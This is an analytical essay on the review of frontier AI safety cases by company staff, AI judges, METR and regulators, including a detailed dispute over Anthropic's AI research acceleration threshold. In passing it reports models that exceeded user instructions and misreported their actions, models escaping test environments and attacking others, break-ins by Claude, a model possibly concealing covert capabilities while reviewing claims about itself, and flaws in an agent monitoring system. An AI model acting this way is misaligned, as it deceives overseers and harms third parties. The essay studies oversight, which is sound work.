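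Later in 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, together with a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. The review resembles OpenAI's dissenting report, except that outsiders could read it. Publication gives internal reviewers a reason to be thorough, because other specialists can see what they missed. It may also make them more guarded than in a private memo.

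Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a capability threshold it calls a "critical capability level". Staff must show in detail how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate. This version also extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A model judged to be below the critical level gets no such review, so that judgement deserves at least as much scrutiny as a safety case.

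| Decision | What staff write | Who reviews it inside | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: continue a training run | Safety case, or documentation approaching one | A dissenter, then senior leaders | Each senior reviewer |
| OpenAI: release a model | Justification that the risk is acceptable | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate; the board committee can delay |
| Anthropic: release a model (2025 policy) | Capability report and, if needed, safeguards report | Internal teams with relevant knowledge | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
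| Google DeepMind: release a model that has reached a critical level (2025 framework) | Safety case | A governance body in the company | The same body |

These arrangements are more definite than the ones companies started with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve frontier AI safety policies. In three that it compared, the developers said only that they intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties.

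### Decisions that changed

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI also said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was held back because, in tests, it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Beaumont calls the decision a delay and IANS calls it a cancellation, but they agree that OpenAI stopped a planned launch.

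This is good evidence that objections from inside OpenAI can stop a release. It does not test the new guidelines, which cover training runs. Beaumont attributes the decision to researchers' concerns and does not mention a formal veto. Tests had revealed the fault in this case, and a reviewer's task is harder when the tests look fine but the argument based on them is weak.

Anthropic's decisions have also changed when an argument failed. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards (AI Safety Level 3) because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. The dispute among senior people about the misalignment rating in August 2026 ended with a higher rating. Raising a rating does less than stopping a model, but outsiders can hold the company to a published rating.

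Outsiders will learn that a head of safety vetoed a training run, or that all three reviewers approved a case the dissenter thought was hopeless, only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it. A developer could publish how many cases its reviewers had examined, sent back and rejected, without revealing anything about its models. A long record with no rejections would be a good reason to ask for some of the dissenting reports, though it would not prove that the reviews were a formality, since teams may withdraw weak cases early.

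### Whether anybody will object

All these procedures depend on employees who are willing to say that a colleague's case is wrong. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives by email, months before the company's models escaped from testing environments and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

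Executives can ignore an email, but under the September guidelines the training team has to respond to a dissenting report. If OpenAI had had that rule earlier and the employees' concern had become part of such a report, someone would have had to explain in writing why the schedule mattered more. The rule doesn't guarantee a good answer, because a training team can respond with a paragraph about existing safeguards. It would then be up to the reviewers with vetoes to reject it.

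David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the main problem is culture rather than rules, because hurrying from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that Robinson resigned after three and a half years and argued in *The Atlantic* in October that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's experience makes the criticism hard to dismiss, although an author of safety reports sees the rush before a launch more closely than the work other teams do between launches.

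Also in October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the board's safety committee and two other oversight groups, the three wrote that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that employees could no longer tell where the limits were. OpenAI defended the dismissals and alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

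The two sides dispute the facts, and the reasons for the dismissals may have had nothing to do with anyone's objections to a safety case. The effect on other employees could be similar either way. Someone asked to write a dissenting report has to guess how OpenAI will treat a harsh one, and will look at what has happened to other safety staff. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns and to set out clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also protect the company, which could then act on a real breach without appearing to punish dissent.

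### AI models as reviewers

Few employees have time to check every step of a document as long as Anthropic's August risk report. A language model can read a long case in minutes and doesn't risk its career by criticizing it, so several groups have tried using models as reviewers.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes experiments in which four models reviewed assurance cases written in GSN. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules and put them in the prompts. Most of the models reviewed the cases fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1, but the researchers concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews. An advantage of using a language model over a program that checks only whether a diagram is connected is that the model also reads the words in the boxes. All four models are now far behind the best ones, so the experiments are more useful as a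 method than as a measure of what AI reviewers can currently do.

Checking a case against explicit criteria is easier than judging whether a piece of safety work is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the second skill by having models choose between the AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. If each pair counts once, the model's score is about 55 correct answers. Random guessing would get at least 55 right about 4 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of several guessing models would do so is higher. The result is therefore only weak evidence that any of the models could do better than guessing.

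Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score slightly below chance may be bad luck, while a score far below it would mean that the model's preferences ran against the experts'. Either way, general progress in AI had not produced a better judge of safety proposals. If people agree with the expert labels only about three times in four, some of the pairs must be close, and a reviewer who disagrees with the label is not always wrong.

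In some ways, an AI model is easier to use for finding holes in a safety case than for choosing between research proposals, because a person can check each objection the model raises. If a model lists 20 possible defeaters and 18 are worthless, an engineer may need an afternoon to discard those 18 but will still gain two that nobody had thought of. A bare verdict that the case is adequate gives the engineer nothing to check. Models are therefore better suited to helping with the dissenting report than to holding a veto.

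Anthropic has also had Claude review the company's own report. This adds a problem that a human reviewer does not have, because the report makes claims about Claude models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Suppose Claude would approve a sound report 90 per cent of the time. If the claim about covert capabilities were false and Claude were hiding this, it might approve the report just as often. Approval would then be equally probable whether or not the claim was true, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure it would provide no evidence for the claim.

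Claude's criticisms are more useful than its approval because people can check them without trusting its motives. A model from another developer would be less likely to be biased in Claude's favor, but it might miss some of the same faults if it was trained on similar data. A company could measure what each model misses by planting faults that its engineers understand in an old case and counting how many each model finds. Human reviewers could take the same test, which would show the company which faults it still needed people to look for.

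## What have outside reviewers found?

Outside reviewers are not under pressure to meet a launch date or please a manager at the company, but they see only what the company agrees to show them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR knew what the public would not see. METR admitted at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

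In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence thin. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in its survey of 16 staff, where one answer is 6 per cent of the sample. The argument also left out the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do the work alone. Reviewers could notice this omission by reading the argument closely, but they would need the survey answers to catch the miscount. The omission turned out to matter more, because by November METR and Anthropic were disagreeing about this kind of acceleration.

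### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on very different terms. For the misalignment section, which makes eight claims, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report. They published their review on 20 October and call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved a point of method, but they changed none of their conclusions.

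Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report. A reviewer can question methodology from the text alone, for example by objecting that Anthropic's four reasons for thinking severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely may overlap. But the reviewer would need the records of a training run to check whether it went as Anthropic describes.

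METR reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research, using a private version of the report and "extensive other non-public data". This review, published on 5 November, was part of a larger investigation inside Anthropic. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it disputed Anthropic's view that those models were below the early warning threshold for automated research, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

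| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | Part of an investigation lasting over eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto it or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What METR could disclose about redactions | That there were none | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them |
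| Main result | Questions about methodology | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed |

Anthropic heavily redacted the investigation done with the most access and made no redactions to the review done with the least. An unredacted review may only mean that the company showed the reviewer little confidential information, so there was little to remove.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The dispute over the threshold concerned a single claim about what Anthropic's models could do for its own researchers. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems.

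Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to do its own calculation, which gave an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

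METR was right about the wording. A reader who learns only that the factor is below two might imagine 1.3 or 1.5. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.2, which would be quite precise for something this hard to measure. The chance that the true factor is above two is then about 44 per cent. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but hardly enough to justify a flat "not yet". Barrett and colleagues distinguish between a claim and the confidence it deserves, and the public got the claim without Anthropic's doubts about it. Anthropic had written down a good defeater, that the factor could plausibly exceed two, but only in the private version.

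The factor of two mattered because it was part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic lists as updated since its previous Risk Report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see its redacted evidence.

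The words "expect" and "plausible" make these conditions fairly easy to meet. An indicator at 1.97, together with the company's admission that it might be above two, comes close to satisfying them. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

There is a respectable argument on Anthropic's side. The claim in the Risk Report compares research with AI to the same research without it, while the threshold compares progress now with progress in an earlier period. The two can come apart. Suppose that progress has doubled, from 1 to 2, and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by

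2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI speeds up its research by less than a factor of two, even though its models are improving twice as fast as before. Whether it had crossed the threshold would depend on whether AI must have caused all of the doubling or only most of it. A policy that triggers new precautions should specify which in advance.

The choice of earlier months used as the baseline can also be disputed. The recent increase in pace will look too large if Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly in those months, and too small if AI was already helping then.

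METR could judge, without contradiction, that the threshold had plausibly been crossed and that the risk was low, because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's separate assessment of acceleration found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

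But a late warning is a problem if progress is accelerating. If Anthropic had allowed a year between the warning and the danger at the old pace, doubling the pace would cut that to six months. Spending three months deciding whether a factor of 1.97 counts as a doubling would then use up half the remaining time.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day as its review, METR published the assessment of acceleration, in which it examined how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that is due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of the material it used, which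 also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

This was more access than METR had expected, Brinsa writes, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not try them. It relied on Anthropic's records, so it could check Anthropic's interpretation of a benchmark score much better than it could check the score itself.

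METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Anyone who dates progress by public launches misses models the company is already using internally. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models made that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

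METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the rate of improvement after October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column of this table shows its estimates in months of progress at the earlier rate.

| Analysis | Times the earlier rate | Old-rate progress in a year |
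|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Range across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |

The confidence interval is the least informative row because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Changing the assumptions about difficulty can bring the estimate down to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers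 do.

The benchmark analysis therefore suggests that the pace of improvement doubled, but does not establish it. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results can be graded. The team said that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The opening sentence of AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. That limit matters because METR is uncertain how far these gains carry over to open-ended work.

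METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part when the increase began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

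In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

### What a public reader can check

METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR had to leave out included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

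Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because if the danger is that AI research is going too fast, publishing ways to speed it up could make the danger worse. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and only someone who has seen the material, as METR had, can tell the difference. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

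METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions matter more, because a summary gives the public only one interpretation of evidence that informed people could read differently, and no way to reach another. If the hidden evidence all supported the same conclusion, a summary by someone trustworthy would be nearly as good as the original.

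Readers can still do some checking. They can dispute the benchmark analysis, since METR reports how much its answer moves under other assumptions. They can also test whether the published figures fit together, as Cotra did with the doubling of progress and the poll result of 12. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of better algorithms and more training compute, so their growth rates add up. If algorithms used to contribute growth of a and compute growth of c, and total growth doubles while c stays the same, then algorithms have to contribute 2a + c. Compared with before, that is

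(2a + c) ÷ a = 2 + c/a

Cotra estimates that if compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers who invent algorithms need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that both matter equally and uses a standard economic formula in which output is the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. Without more compute, doubling output requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a speedup of around tenfold.

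That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because Cotra knew the poll result when making these assumptions. Cotra also says that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The calculation does show that the two published numbers, a twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company, are compatible.

A change in the reviewers' opinion is also informative. Mowshowitz writes that METR had not expected substantial acceleration, but reported it after seeing the evidence. This gives an outsider who can't see that evidence some reason to believe it is strong. The outsider still can't tell from METR's change of opinion whether, for example, AI's share is 80 per cent or 50.

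Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 per cent, so readers have to take METR's word for that figure. They also cannot see the forecasts, which would have been easy to check later against what happened. METR could ask to publish old forecasts once their dates had passed, when they would be less useful to a competitor.

If the public version were drawn as an assurance case, the diagram would show a clear top claim, a few pieces of evidence, a list of labels for the rest, and METR's judgement in place of most of the argument. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing"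 is premature until there are. The argument about 1.97 supports this, because METR and Anthropic had the same figures and still disagreed about what to tell people, partly because the claim did not define its terms.

### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

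METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. During the acceleration assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such cases will recur because few people have the skills to review a frontier developer, and the developers want to hire them.

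METR was more independent financially. It took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Taking no payment avoids the usual problem with auditors, whose clients can take their fees elsewhere. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

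Publication rights improved during the autumn. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR had ten business days of access to the model for a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. The terms of the October misalignment review, which METR had agreed to earlier, still included a veto.

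On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Removing the veto matters more than the remaining redactions, because a company can use a veto to hide a reviewer's disagreement. Under the November terms, Anthropic could remove METR's evidence, but METR could disclose that it had been removed.

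METR depends on companies most for access. Midway through the acceleration assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on the question, so the decision does not imply that the answer was embarrassing, but it does show that the company under review decides what a reviewer may investigate. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that worry might lead a reviewer to soften its criticism without being asked.

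METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic, though Gyges is right that it has no authority. The objection about staffing also has some force, since two and a half people cannot check the work of a whole company. But METR told the public that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said they had not, and that Anthropic had hidden most of the best evidence. A reviewer trying to please its host would have left out all three. METR did agree with Anthropic's overall view of the risk in both May and November. That could mean that Anthropic assesses risk well or that METR is lenient, and we can't tell which from the published evidence.

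More reviewers would help more than stricter rules for METR. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Reviewers from different professional circles are less likely to share friends, or assumptions about which risks matter. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test, readers do not have to decide how independent the first team was.

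Preparing for an outside review can also uncover missed evidence before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's first search for real break-ins by Claude overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth incident. The company found them while assembling records to share with METR.

### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published by Stephen Casper and three co-authors on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after evaluators published their findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the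 standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. They counted a response only if the company described a particular mitigation, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The study found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

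The definition is strict, so the 86 per cent may include warnings that companies acted on. A developer might fix a fault after a private email from an evaluator and never mention either, or change course without saying why. METR complained in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked acceleration short of full automation, and by July Anthropic had a threshold for acceleration. The complaint may have influenced the change, but the timing doesn't prove it, and a new threshold is not a mitigation under the study's definition.

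There is good reason to insist on public responses to reviewers' findings, just as there is to keep the answers to defeaters in an assurance case. If a developer fixes a problem without saying so, the model may be safer, but readers can't tell whether the problem was fixed or ignored. A sentence naming the finding and the fix would take the developer very little effort.

Even a public response may be hard to check. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in actual use, and that METR has not verified this. The reviewers could check the patches on a follow-up visit if OpenAI allowed one.

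The Belfer Center study compares evaluators' position with that of oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Some companies have some of these mechanisms internally. For example, OpenAI's training team has to respond to a dissenting report from a colleague, but METR's terms don't require Anthropic to respond to METR. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, he cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Those supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

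## What must developers show to governments?

To run a production platform in British waters, an oil company must send the regulator a safety case and wait for it to be accepted before starting. The company must then follow the procedures described in the case, and it remains responsible for the platform's safety. Offshore oil is a useful comparison because the operator has to argue that the platform is safe, and the regulator can reject that argument. None of the American or European laws on frontier AI requires this much.

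| Regime, and its status in December 2026 | What the developer writes | Who receives it | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore platforms (in force) | Safety case | Offshore regulator | Withhold acceptance, so the platform cannot operate |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of internal risk | The public; summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | Seek civil penalties for breaches |
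| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same framework and transparency report | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Write rules and enforce the act's duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028) | Similar documents | The public, the state and an independent auditor | Seek penalties of up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Model report explaining why the risks are acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office | Act against the model under the AI Act, usually after release |

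### Disclosure in three American states

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties are in section 22757.12, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. When the company releases a frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

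The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

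These are duties to disclose. If a model solves 12 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, the developer has to summarise the test and the result. It doesn't have to explain why 12 per cent is low enough, or even claim that the model is safe to release. The act allows the developer to put all this in a system card.

Another provision comes closer to regulating the argument by barring a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer accused of misleading people about what its model can do would want a record of its reasons and the objections it considered. The act therefore gives developers some reason to write an assurance case, which is such a record. It also gives them a reason to claim as little as possible,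 because saying less about a model's safety lowers the risk of making a false statement.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The act requires the Office to review reports of safety incidents but not these summaries, and it doesn't let the Office send back a weak one. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the act. However, a company can comply fully and still have a bad argument for releasing its model.

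Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 aims to generate evidence for later policies. It would therefore be unfair to judge the act only as a failed safety case law. Ziosi and colleagues also say that the act leaves companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and that public bodies then verify what the companies say. But public bodies can't verify much from a summary. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

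Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. For a safety case, the main difference is who receives it. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive developers' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California*). A specialised office may become better at reading these reports than an emergency agency, but much depends on whom it hires.

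Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that a developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit duty and the duty to have a framework both begin in January 2028.

A compliance audit can check whether a company did what it promised. If the framework calls for 40 hacking exercises, the auditor can confirm that the company ran all 40 and reported the scores honestly. But if the exercises demand skills that a real attacker wouldn't need, the company could pass the audit with a worthless inability argument. METR's criticisms of Anthropic in May 2026 were partly about this kind of reasoning, which a compliance audit need not examine.

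The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and the leading developers are much larger. If customers heard about an adverse audit, the damage to a developer's reputation might hurt it more than the fine.

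### The European model report

The EU asks for an argument. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Before placing such a model on the market, a company that has signed the code writes a model report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain:

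- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The developer of the model that solves 12 per cent of the hacking exercises would now have to say, for instance, that real attacks on a power company become likely only above 30 per cent, and that the gap allows for better prompts and tools than the testers used. It might add that the argument would fail if a new tool doubled the score. A reviewer can dispute each of these statements. The second item in Measure 7.2 amounts to a list of possible defeaters, which is more than SB 53 requires.

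Measure 7.3 requires the developer to explain how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the results compare with those of people. The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If one sample in 20 reveals a fault in the test's set-up, five random samples will miss it 77 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, but someone there must first suspect a problem.

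The AI Office gets the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them (Measure 7.7). The public has no right to the full text. Officials with this access would have avoided much of the difficulty that readers had with METR's review of Anthropic.

The code still falls short of the offshore regime. The company must provide the report by the time it places the model on the market but doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept it, so the office may have no time to read it before then. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company has sent an interim one and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the justification but doesn't have to include the test results, so officials could receive the conclusion three weeks before most of the evidence.

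After the AI Office has read the report, the Commission can still reject a model by asking the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93 of the AI Act. By then, people may already depend on the model, and the Commission can't use this power to recover published weights.

Signatories choose their own standard of acceptable risk. Measure 1.1 requires them to describe and justify their criteria, including tiers of risk, but a company that sets a lenient standard can write a valid argument that its model meets it. Measure 7.2 also does not require subclaims or a stated link between each test and the conclusion. A well-organised safety case would satisfy the measure, but several pages of prose might too, and the AI Office would then have to reconstruct the argument.

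Measure 8.1 is stricter about who should review risk inside a company. One way to fulfil it is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. OpenAI's head of research would not qualify for this role, although the company's training guidelines give the head or vice-president of research a veto.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. A company may show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act in other ways, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office could begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. On that timetable, by December 2026 the office had been able to enforce the rules for only four months, and only for new models.

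CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice and would improve safety if companies adopted it widely. The chapter may already have had some influence. OpenAI promises a justification for each release in its Frontier Governance Framework, and the wording of that promise is very similar to Measure 7.2.

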